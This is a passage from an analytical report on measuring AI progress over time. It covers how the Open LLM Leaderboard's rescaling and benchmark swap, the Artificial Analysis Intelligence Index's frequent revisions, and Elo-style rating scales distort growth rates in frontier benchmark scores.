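| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems from school competitions | 0% | 71 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions, such as "use format y" | 0% | 90 | 90.0 |
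| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied reasoning tasks | Varies by task | 83 | 76.7 |

In *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again*, a draft of the announcement, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) explain that they looked for tests that were reviewed by humans or widely used, had clear grading and showed little sign of contamination. GPQA is available only through an access form, and MuSR and MMLU-Pro were too new for many models to have trained on them. Fourrier and colleagues also had to limit the cost of each run, so they left out several candidates and every test that needs another AI model as a judge.

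Both titles include a promise to make the leaderboard "steep again", so anyone who calculates a growth rate from version 2 is measuring a slope that the maintainers deliberately tried to increase.

### Setting guesses to zero

The first version averaged raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed in reply to a question from Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. The second version rescales each score before averaging, so that guessing earns 0 points and a perfect result earns 100. If $s$ is the raw score in percent and $f$ the score expected from guessing, the rescaled score is

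$$s' = \max\left(0,\; 100 \cdot \frac{s - f}{100 - f}\right)$$

The maximum in the formula sets every score below the guessing rate to 0, so a model can't get negative points for bad luck (maintainer's reply to Ilyasch2, *Raw results to normalized results*).

The announcement illustrates the effect with two weak models and two hard tests. One test requires the model to write its own answer. The other offers two options for each question, so guessing scores 50 percent.

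| | Written test | Two-option test, raw | Two-option test, rescaled | Raw average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Model A leads on raw scores only because it was slightly luckier at guessing, and rescaling puts model B ahead. The announcement incorrectly gives rescaled scores of 0 for A and about 1 for B on the two-option test. The formula gives 4 and 0, but B still leads overall. The reversal depends on the rule that sets negative scores to zero. Without it, B would get −20 on the two-option test and an average of −5, and A would still lead.

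Hugging Face notes that rescaling effectively changes the tests' weights. After rescaling, a raw point counts for $100/(100-f)$ times as much, where $f$ is the percentage score expected from random guessing: 1.11 times on MMLU-Pro, 1.33 times on GPQA and twice as much on a two-option test. Its value is unchanged on IFEval and MATH. The six tests still have equal nominal weights, but progress on the multiple-choice tests now counts for more.

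In Hugging Face's announcement, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, scored 4.92 on GPQA, while the version without chat training scored 19.67. Hugging Face describes this as a loss of 15 points. Converting these rescaled scores back gives raw scores of 28.7 and 39.8 percent, a loss of 11 points.

For MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, the maintainers rescale each task separately and then average the results. MuSR's murder mysteries have two options and its team-allocation puzzles have three, and the maintainers assume five for its object-placement puzzles. Because of these differences, rescaling can reverse the order of two models with similar raw scores. On MuSR, 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B has a higher raw score than the company's Yi-1.5-34B-Chat (43.3 against 42.8 percent) but a lower rescaled score (12.0 against 13.1).

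The guessing rates are approximate. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions have between three and nine options instead of ten. The true guessing rate is therefore between 10.2 and 14 percent, and a model that only guesses could get up to 4.4 rescaled points, which would add at most 0.7 points to its overall average. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt asked about the same problem with those puzzles, which have two to five options and not always five. These errors are too small to explain the June 2024 drop, but they could determine which of two weak models ranks higher.

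### How much of the drop came from harder tests

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new leaderboard at launch with 43.02, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. No model in the first table averaged above 81.3, so Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score can have fallen by at most 38 points.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct allows a closer comparison. Abacus.AI ran it on the six old benchmarks and reported an average of 78.8 in its model description *Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct*. Abacus.AI used a newer harness without the colon fault, so the leaderboard's own GSM8K score would have been lower. The model's average on the new benchmarks was 36.67, about 42 points below Abacus.AI's figure.

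One way to split the drop between rescaling and the change of benchmarks is to calculate what the model would have scored if Hugging Face had only rescaled the old benchmarks. TruthfulQA has no simple guessing rate, so the calculation uses the lowest score in the first table, 27.9, instead.

| Old benchmark | Raw score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Assumed guessing score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
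| ARC | 71.4 | 25 | 61.9 |
| HellaSwag | 85.7 | 25 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | 80.0 | 25 | 73.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.8 | 27.9 | 47.0 |
| Winogrande | 82.9 | 50 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 0 | 91.1 |
| **Average** | **78.8** | | **70.0** |

Rescaling alone would have lowered the model's average by about 9 points, and the change of benchmarks would account for the other 33 points of the drop. If the floor for TruthfulQA were set at 50, the rescaled average would be 4 points lower.

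How much of the drop is attributed to harder tests and how much to rescaling depends on which step is applied first. Rescaling takes more points from a low multiple-choice score than from a high one, because lucky guesses make up more of a low score, so it has a larger effect on the new tests, where scores are lower. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, fourth at the launch of version 2, averages 45.6 on the new benchmarks before rescaling and 33.4 after, a difference of 12 points. If rescaling lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's average by about as much, the new benchmarks account for the other 30 points of its 42-point drop. In either order, harder tests account for roughly three quarters of the drop and rescaling for the rest.

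"Harder tests" is a loose label for that larger part, which also includes any advantage the model had from contaminated questions in the old set and any effect of the new software. The maintainers had checked the harness by hand before the launch, repaired inconsistent example questions and overly strict stopping rules, and added support for chat templates, the formatting that chat models expect around a user's message. Nobody can work out the effect of these changes from the published averages.

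The models' order changed less than their scores. Five of the old top ten, including both leaders, kept a relatively stable rank. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA correlated with the old MMLU scores, and MATH scores mostly correlated with GSM8K scores. The exceptions included the models that the colon fault had penalised, and others that had done well on GSM8K but scored almost nothing on MATH. Contamination, the difficulty of MATH, or the long-winded answers that Hugging Face observed in some chat models could each explain this second group.

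### Growth within each version and across the break

The top score on version 2 rose from 43.0 at launch to 52.1 in the final table. The last result files on Hugging Face date from 8 and 9 March 2025, so the score gained 9 points in a little over eight months, or about 13 points a year.

That gain may include small changes in scoring. *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted by the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot, lists the six component scores of Qwen2-72B-Instruct next to its published average of 43.02, but the six scores average 42.5. At least one component score probably changed between the two calculations. The half-point difference equals 6 percent of the gain.

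For version 1, the data give an upper limit on how fast the top score rose. The table lists StableBeluga2, a fine-tuned model from Stability AI, with a date of 9 September 2023 and an average of 67.4. The best model at that time scored at least as much, so the top score rose by no more than 14 points between then and late June 2024, or at most 17.5 points a year.

On a chart joining the two versions, the top score falls by 38 points between 25 and 26 June 2024. The joined series falls from 67.4 for StableBeluga2 to 52.1 at the end of version 2, 18 months later, or about 10 points a year. Yet the best open models improved throughout the period, at least as measured by the version in use at the time.

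The two growth rates, up to 17.5 points a year and then 13, are not directly comparable, because rescaling doubles every gain on a two-option test. Reading the lower rate as a slowdown is a more tempting mistake than trusting the fall in scores.

The S-curve from the previous section can be used to estimate this effect, assuming that all the tests have the same discrimination and a ceiling of 100 percent. With the old scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the new scores of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the version 2 average would rise about 43 percent faster than the old one for the same improvement in capability. Rescaling alone accounts for 40 of the 43 percent. The new benchmarks add little because the curve is fairly flat at both high and low scores, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct already had 80 points on IFEval but only 16 on GPQA and 17 on MuSR. If faulty questions put the old ceilings well below 100, the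 new benchmarks would account for more of the increase. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that much of the promised steepness came from rescaling the scores.

Adding 38.3 points to every version 2 score would close the gap and raise the final top score to 90.4. But the chart would then combine raw points before the break with rescaled points after it, and another 10 points of progress would take the series past 100, the maximum on the old scale.

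The maintainers also ran older models on version 2, which allows some comparison with the past. The final table lists when developers uploaded each model and when someone submitted it for testing. 01.AI uploaded Yi-34B-Chat on 22 November 2023 and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat on 10 May 2024. On the new benchmarks they average 24.2 and 33.4, a gain of 9 points in under six months, and MATH accounts for almost 40 percent of that gain. Both models were submitted on 12 June 2024, so a series arranged by submission date would show the gain as a difference between two models from the same day.

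This pair shows one developer's progress, not the frontier's. But it shows how an analyst can use the new scale to measure growth from before the benchmark change, as long as enough of the older leading models have scores on the new benchmarks.

### Which frontier the leaderboard measured

The leaderboard accepted only open models, whose weights anyone can download, so its top score tracks progress among the best open models on the list rather than across the whole field. Some of that progress may be open models catching up with closed ones such as GPT-4.

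Version 2 also left out some of the leading open models. The largest model in its final table has 141 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Meta had released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the even larger DeepSeek-V3 came out that December. Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity in its computing cluster, which also limited how many models it could test. In version 2, it let users vote on which submissions to run first. A rise in the top score could therefore reflect the order in which models were tested.

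Many of the submissions were modified copies of other models. Users fine-tuned a company's model on additional data, or merged several models by combining their weights, sometimes in more than 20 successive steps. According to Fourrier and colleagues, a merged model can inherit contamination from a parent whose history nobody remembers, which happened several times in the first year. They add that merging models chosen for their high scores on the leaderboard's tests tends to raise those scores without making the result more useful in practice. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to score above their actual performance.

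A frontier series is especially sensitive to this because it includes only the maximum. Suppose users submit 100 variants of one model, all equally capable, and their averages scatter with a standard deviation of half a point. The best variant will score about 1.25 points above the true level, and the difference will appear in the series as progress, equal to five weeks of growth at 13 points a year. The real scatter is unknown, and many entries are not independent. For example, two entries from one user, T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1, have identical scores to the sixth decimal.

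The maintainers tried to direct attention to models from established developers and trusted community members by labelling them "maintainer's choice". An analyst can similarly use the table's labels to exclude merged models or keep only those from official providers. This removes much of the selection effect, although a company's own model may also be contaminated.

A series of top scores can also miss progress further down the table. Hugging Face reviewed about 7,400 models from the leaderboard's first version and found a strong trend from larger to smaller models, even as performance improved, which makes models cheaper to run.

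### The end of the leaderboard

The leaderboard ended with its second version. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that it was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended several leaderboards that other groups maintain, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. burtenshaw wrote that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user objected that hobbyists had lost the place to compare their models with everyone else's. The evaluation team's Hugging Face page, *OpenEvals*, now lists the leaderboard as an archived project with more than 11,000 evaluated models.

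When the leaderboard closed, IFEval was the only benchmark in the second set close to its maximum, with a best rescaled score of 90. The best rescaled scores were 29 on GPQA and 39 on MuSR, so saturation of the second set was not the reason for the closure.

Hugging Face has since moved to a decentralised system. Its *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes the old leaderboard in the past tense, alongside community leaderboards and results on individual benchmarks. Under the new system, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* calls a work in progress, scores are stored in each model's own files and appear automatically on the benchmark's page. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download the resulting rankings, one benchmark at a time. The new system does not continue the old six-benchmark average, so to place a current model on either of the old scales,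 an analyst would have to run all six of that scale's tests with the software settings of the time.

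## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from version 1 to version 5

The Open LLM Leaderboard replaced all its benchmarks once and closed nine months later. Artificial Analysis has kept its Intelligence Index running since January 2024 by revising it repeatedly, releasing eight new versions between June and November 2026. The index includes closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude series, so its top score tracks the best models in the whole field. That score was 73 in July 2025 and 65 in November 2026.

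### Version history

The table condenses the list of all versions at the end of Artificial Analysis's methodology page and adds exact dates from the firm's announcements. For versions 1.0 to 2.0, the list includes only the dates.

| Version | Start | Main changes | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 11 February 2025 | – | – |
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | Added IFBench and AIME 2025; removed MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | Changed |
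| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | Added AA-LCR | Changed |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom | Changed |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | Agents, coding, general and science 25% each |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | New editions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench; removed IFBench | Agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% |
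| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | New graders | Same |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, general 30%, coding 20%, science 20% |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced 2.1; AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking | Same |
| 4.3.1, 4.3.2 | September 2026 | New judges and a new way of fitting ratings | Same |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | Five components removed, four added, one upgraded | Knowledge work, coding, science and general 25% each |
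| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | CritPt v2 regraded | Same |

Version 4.0 dropped three well-known tests: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). According to VentureBeat, the leading models scored so high on the older tests that the results no longer helped buyers choose between them. The three replacements left models much more room to improve. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the best score at launch was 11.5 percent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

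With version 4.1, Artificial Analysis moved the index towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a command line or business programs. The firm wanted harder, more realistic tasks that would better separate the leading models. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it had become saturated.

By September the firm was building version 5, and it released parts of the work early as versions 4.2 and 4.3. The two came out three days apart, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Besides addressing saturation, the firm wanted to stop developers from tuning their models to public questions. It therefore put 40 percent of the weight of version 4.2 on tests with private questions or answers, twice the share in version 4.1. The share rose to 45 percent in version 4.3 and 60 percent in version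 5.0.

### How much of the content changed

The next table shows the weight of each component, in percent, since June 2026.

| Component | What it tests | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office work in many occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Bank customer support | 14 | 5 | – | – |
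| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business programs | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on the command line | 16 | 10 | 10 (new edition) | 10 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research work on the command line | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 (new edition) |
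| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, and holding back when unsure | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 (upgraded) |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional PDFs | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |

None of version 4.0's ten components remains in the index in its original form. IFBench, GPQA Diamond, SciCode, AA-LCR and GDPval-AA have been removed. τ³-Banking replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking three months later. Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-Omniscience remain, but in newer editions. Version 5.0 appeared little more than four months after version 4.1, and none of version 4.1's components carried over unchanged.

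The change from version 4.3 to version 5.0 affected about two thirds of the index. FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and the new CritPt made up half of the weight in version 5.0, and the upgraded AA-Omniscience made up another 15 percent. The remaining 35 percent came from tests that Artificial Analysis kept, although it halved the weight of one of them, GDP.pdf.

These changes differ considerably in size. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected others. Models scored an average of 2 points lower on the test's own scale, and the median drop was 0.6 points. CritPt changed much more. Its second edition has 70 problems, but the index excludes the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72 percent on the remaining 40. If it also solves the excluded problems every time,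 it would score 84 percent on the full set, and excluding them would by itself lower its index score by 1.2 points.

In January the best score on the original CritPt was 11.5 percent. Some of the rise since then is because models can now run code while they work on the problems, but much of it is probably real progress in physics. The index records only part of that progress, because the firm removed the problems on which the leading models had become completely reliable.

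### The top score as a reader sees it

Most of the scores in the next table come from the firm's announcements. The scores for the end of version 3.0 and for 31 May 2026 come from copies by Aigazine and lmlearning.cn.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.0 | Grok 4 | 73 |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
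| 31 May 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| 9 June 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 24 July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| 6 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| 7 September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| 28 October 2026 | 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
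| November 2026 | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The top score in the last column falls by 8 points in sixteen months, or 6 points a year, but each of the three drops coincides with a change of version.

Version 4.0 lasted long enough to estimate a growth rate from it alone. From its launch to the end of May, the top score rose by 11 points, or about 27 points a year. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5, which raises the rate to about 35. Both rates are measured from the launch of version 4.0. GPT-5.2 was already on the market in December, and measuring from mid-December would lower each rate by four or five points. Within this single version, the estimate therefore ranges from under 25 to about 35 points a year, depending on whether Claude Fable 5 is included and which of two start dates, about three weeks apart, is used.

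Versions that were in use for less time give even less reliable slopes. The rise from 58 on 27 October to 65 in November is equivalent to at least 75 points a year, on a scale that ends at 100.

Equal scores can be as misleading as falling ones when the index changes between them. Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 both scored 73, five months apart, but Artificial Analysis changed the index's components three times in between. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. These scores don't show that progress stalled, because Fable 5 scored 50 under version 4.3 in September, 3 points behind the leaders at the time.

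The firm's statements about records and thresholds also apply only to the version in force. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) called Claude Fable 5.1's 66 points "the highest score we have measured", although Grok 4 had scored 73 a year earlier. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) the firm reported that six laboratories had a model above 50, compared with two in early June. But the website showed version 4.0 in early June. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking dated 7 June, lists models from eight developers above 50, and lmlearning.cn adds a ninth, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The firm's comparison is sound because it uses version 4.1 for both dates, but it can't be checked against what the website showed in June.

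Comparing scores from different versions of the index can make an improvement look like a decline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57.2 points on 7 June, and its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, had 53 on 30 September. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the older model scored 30 on the version in use in September, so the gain on that version was 23 points.

Even within a version, an analyst has to decide which models to count. When version 4.1 appeared, Fable 5 led with 60 points but was unavailable to users, and the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 56. Fable 5's first score also included responses from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passes some requests on to that model and did so in about 8 percent of the index's tasks.

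### The same models under two versions

Comparing one model's scores under two versions isolates the effect of the version change. Version 4.2 was in use for only three days, so the table compares 4.1.1 directly with 4.3. Most scores are whole numbers, so each change may be off by up to a point.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3.0 to 4.0** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
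| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| **4.0 to 4.1** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |
| **4.1 to 4.1.1** | | | |
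| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 | +2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 52 | +1 |
| **4.1.1 to 4.3** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| **4.3 to 5.0** | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
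| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44 | 32 | −12 |

The version 4.0 launch scores come from The Decoder, and most of the later version 4.0 scores come from MEO Advisors. Three of the July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and the August scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 come from Willison (2026). GLM-5.3's score under version 4.3 comes from a post by Artificial Analysis.

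The change to version 4.1 lowered the three leaders' scores by about 5 points each and the other five models' scores by between 7.5 and 12. Adding a constant to the new scores therefore can't restore the old ones. Multiplying by a fixed factor can't either, because Opus 4.8 kept 91 percent of its score and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro kept only 78 percent. The ranking also changed, as DeepSeek V4 Pro went from behind MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro to level with MiniMax M3 and ahead of the other two.

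Version 5.0 again widened the gap between strong and weak models, but this time the scores of two leading models rose. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percent on GDP.pdf, whose weight Artificial Analysis halved, and 63 percent on the new Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 5 percent of the index's weight from the first test to the second adds 1.5 points to Astra's total. Most of the open models tested scored under 10 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science. Because that test makes up 15 percent of the index, it adds 9.5 points to Astra's total but less than 1.5 to each of theirs.

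According to the version 5 announcement, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader had widened from 3 points to 12. No model had changed, so the extra 9 points came from the new tests. The new tests may well show a weakness of open models that the old ones missed. But an analyst who converts the gap into months at a fixed number of points per month would conclude that open models' lag had quadrupled when the index changed version.

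Version changes can greatly alter the measured growth rate between two models. Claude Fable 5 was 7.7 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 4.0, 14 ahead under 4.1 and 20 ahead under 4.3. An analyst measuring progress from the older model to the newer one would therefore find a rate 2.6 times as high under 4.3 as under 4.0. The gaps between other pairs hardly changed. Fable 5.1, for example, was 4 points ahead of Fable 5 under version 4.1.1 and 3 points ahead under 4.3. The two Fable models are presumably good at much the same things, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro lost most where the firm added agentic work.

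A third pair shows the effect of a single component. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points when version 4.2 appeared, and by 6 points three days later under version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 59.1 percent on the new Terminal-Bench and Sol scored 39.9 percent. At a weight of 10 percent, that difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's lead. The previous edition of Terminal-Bench left little room for such a difference, since Fable 5.1 had already scored 91.4 percent on it.

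The small update to version 4.1.1 changed only the graders and the edition of one test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7. The published scores of the three leading models rose by 2 points, apparently more than those of most models. At the pace of growth measured on version 4.0, a 2-point rise would take about four weeks, but this one happened without a new model.

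Artificial Analysis pointed out that the rankings had stayed largely the same. Comparing rankings is a fair test for a buyer, but it reveals little about growth. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services falls, using a quality scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu left out the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of the models barely moved, with a correlation of 0.998, but the spacing between them shifted enough to change the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

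Announcements concentrate on the best models, so even the weaker ones in the table were among the leading models of their kind. The pairs therefore don't show how the version changes affected models with scores of 10 or 20.

### From exam questions to agentic work

In the summer of 2025, the index still contained competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Version 3.0 added the first two agentic tests. Agentic tests, defined here as those in which a model uses tools over many steps, made up 50 percent of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40 percent in versions 4.2 and 4.3, and 60 percent in version 5.0. The version 5.0 share rises to 70 percent if it includes CritPt, where models now solve problems using a program that runs their code.

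Artificial Analysis describes the index as a measure of capability "across tasks reflecting real-world usage today", so its content has to change when people use AI differently. A series spanning several versions therefore compares how well 2025 models answered exam questions with how well 2026 models do office work. Progress in competition mathematics, for instance, has added nothing to the index since January 2026, because the index no longer has a component for that subject.

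Agentic scores also depend more on test conditions. The model needs a harness, a program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The firm switched to a different harness for Terminal-Bench in version 4.3, when it introduced the new tasks. It also sets the limits on steps and time. These conditions may account for part of any difference between the two editions.

The amount spent on each answer also affects scores more in version 5.0. Developers offer their models at several effort levels, and at higher levels a model works longer and produces more text. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest levels grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5.0, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 to 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at the maximum, at ten times the cost per task. The frontier series normally uses the highest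 level, so it rises when a developer adds a more expensive setting, and it rises more in version 5.0 than it would have before. The wider gaps may also mean that version 5.0 gives more points for the same improvement, whatever its source, but effort is only a rough stand-in for capability because it helps most on long tasks.

Fable 5.1 is an example of how extra effort and progress can both raise a score. It scored 4 points more than Fable 5 under version 4.1.1 but produced about 1.7 times as much text. At the next lower effort level, it was still 3 points ahead and cost less per task than Fable 5, so most of the gain did not require extra spending.

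### Estimated scores for older models

Artificial Analysis has also labelled some of its scores, especially those of older models, as estimates pending independent evaluation, which weakens the early part of the series. An analyst who had drawn trend lines from the firm's data acknowledged in an online discussion that it was unclear how the firm had arrived at the estimates and that its data service did not clearly mark them, so they had stayed in the analysis. YafahEdelman replied that this was potentially significant, because the earlier parts of the trend lines came from "a source we know nothing about". The firm does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

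An error at the start of a series affects every growth rate measured from that point. Suppose the firm estimated an early leading model's score at 20 points, and two years later the leading model scores 60. The measured growth is 20 points a year, but the true figure would be 24 if the early model would have scored 12, or 16 if it would have scored 28. An analyst can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low without knowing how the firm made them. The safest course is to start the series with the first leading model that the firm tested itself, even if that leaves only a year or two of data.

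Each new version makes the problem worse, because old models have to be tested again and may no longer be available. Google deprecated Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two leaders in December 2025, while version 4.0 was still in force. Artificial Analysis had been using the model as a grader for GDPval-AA and had to replace it. Once a developer switches off a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it again, and any later score has to be an estimate. Open models can still be tested by anyone with enough computing power.

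### Revising often or keeping an old version alive

The case for frequent revision is that most readers want the index to help them choose a model now. In July 2026 the top three models on version 4.1 were within three points of one another, and another test on which they all score 90 percent would do little to help a buyer choose between them. Private test sets also help readers interested in growth, because they reduce the risk of contamination. Artificial Analysis argued that each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 "stands on its own merits", and each is easy to defend individually.

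Together, however, the version changes meant that the index never stayed the same for even two months in the part of 2026 after June. The firm could have kept calculating version 4.1.1 for new leading models alongside the later versions. That version was far from saturated in September, when its best model had 66 points, with 59 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 62 percent on SciCode. A parallel series would have given an unbroken record from August to the end of the year and shown how much of the 13-point drop in September came from the change in tests.

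A growth series needs only the models that set a new record, so it would take only a handful of extra runs a year. According to The Decoder, a full run of version 4.0 cost from $988 for Gemini 3 Pro to $2,322 for GPT-5.2. Newer models are more expensive, and Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200 to run on Humanity's Last Exam alone. Even at several times the version 4.0 price, the extra runs would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year at most.

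An old version kept running alongside the new one would also have become less useful over time. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were close to the maximum by September, GPQA Diamond was saturated, and the public questions would have become steadily less trustworthy. The parallel series would have been useful for perhaps a year, which is much longer than any version since 4.0 has lasted.

Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench, GPQA Diamond and τ³-Banking on new models and reports GDPval-AA separately. It has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and has replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom with newer editions. Its current results therefore lack some of the components needed to calculate a version 3.0 or 4.0 score for a model released today. The firm uses its Progress Index for comparisons over time.

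## Ratings and win rates, whose scale depends on who is compared

Office work rarely has an answer key, so a judge can pick the better of two business plans more easily than work out what share of each is correct. GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase therefore compare models with each other and convert the results into ratings. GDPval-AA counted towards the Intelligence Index until October 2026, and AA-Briefcase still does. A rating gives a model's position relative to other models, so its growth over time also depends on which models are compared, who judges them and how the maintainers calculate the ratings.

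### From wins to ratings

The Elo system ties a difference in ratings to a chance of winning. In the formula given in *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a model with rating $R_A$ beats a model with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their comparisons. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76 percent, and a 400-point lead to 91 percent.

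Chess ratings change after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1000 and win one game each, with at most 32 points at stake per game, the winner of the second game finishes 3 points ahead. Letting order matter makes some sense for people, whose form changes, but less for a model that stays the same after release. Two platforms that rate AI models, *GenAI Arena* (2024) and *SciArena* (2025), therefore follow Chatbot Arena and fit all comparisons at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores their order.

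The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength $\pi$, and model A beats model B with probability $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Setting $R = 400\log_{10}\pi$ turns this into the Elo formula. Doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against every opponent and adds about 120 points to its rating.

Strengths have a true zero, the strength of a model that always loses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this makes them a proper ratio scale, but only for the odds of winning. The best chess programs never lose to people, but that doesn't make them infinitely better at chess. If the frontier gains 120 rating points a year, the best model's odds against any fixed opponent double every year, but this doesn't measure how much better its work has become.

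### Why the anchor is harmless

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1000 to every rating doesn't change its predictions. Moving the anchor is therefore pure rebasing, since it shifts every rating by the same constant and leaves growth in points unchanged. But an analyst who compares a rating from before the move with one from after it will count the constant as growth.

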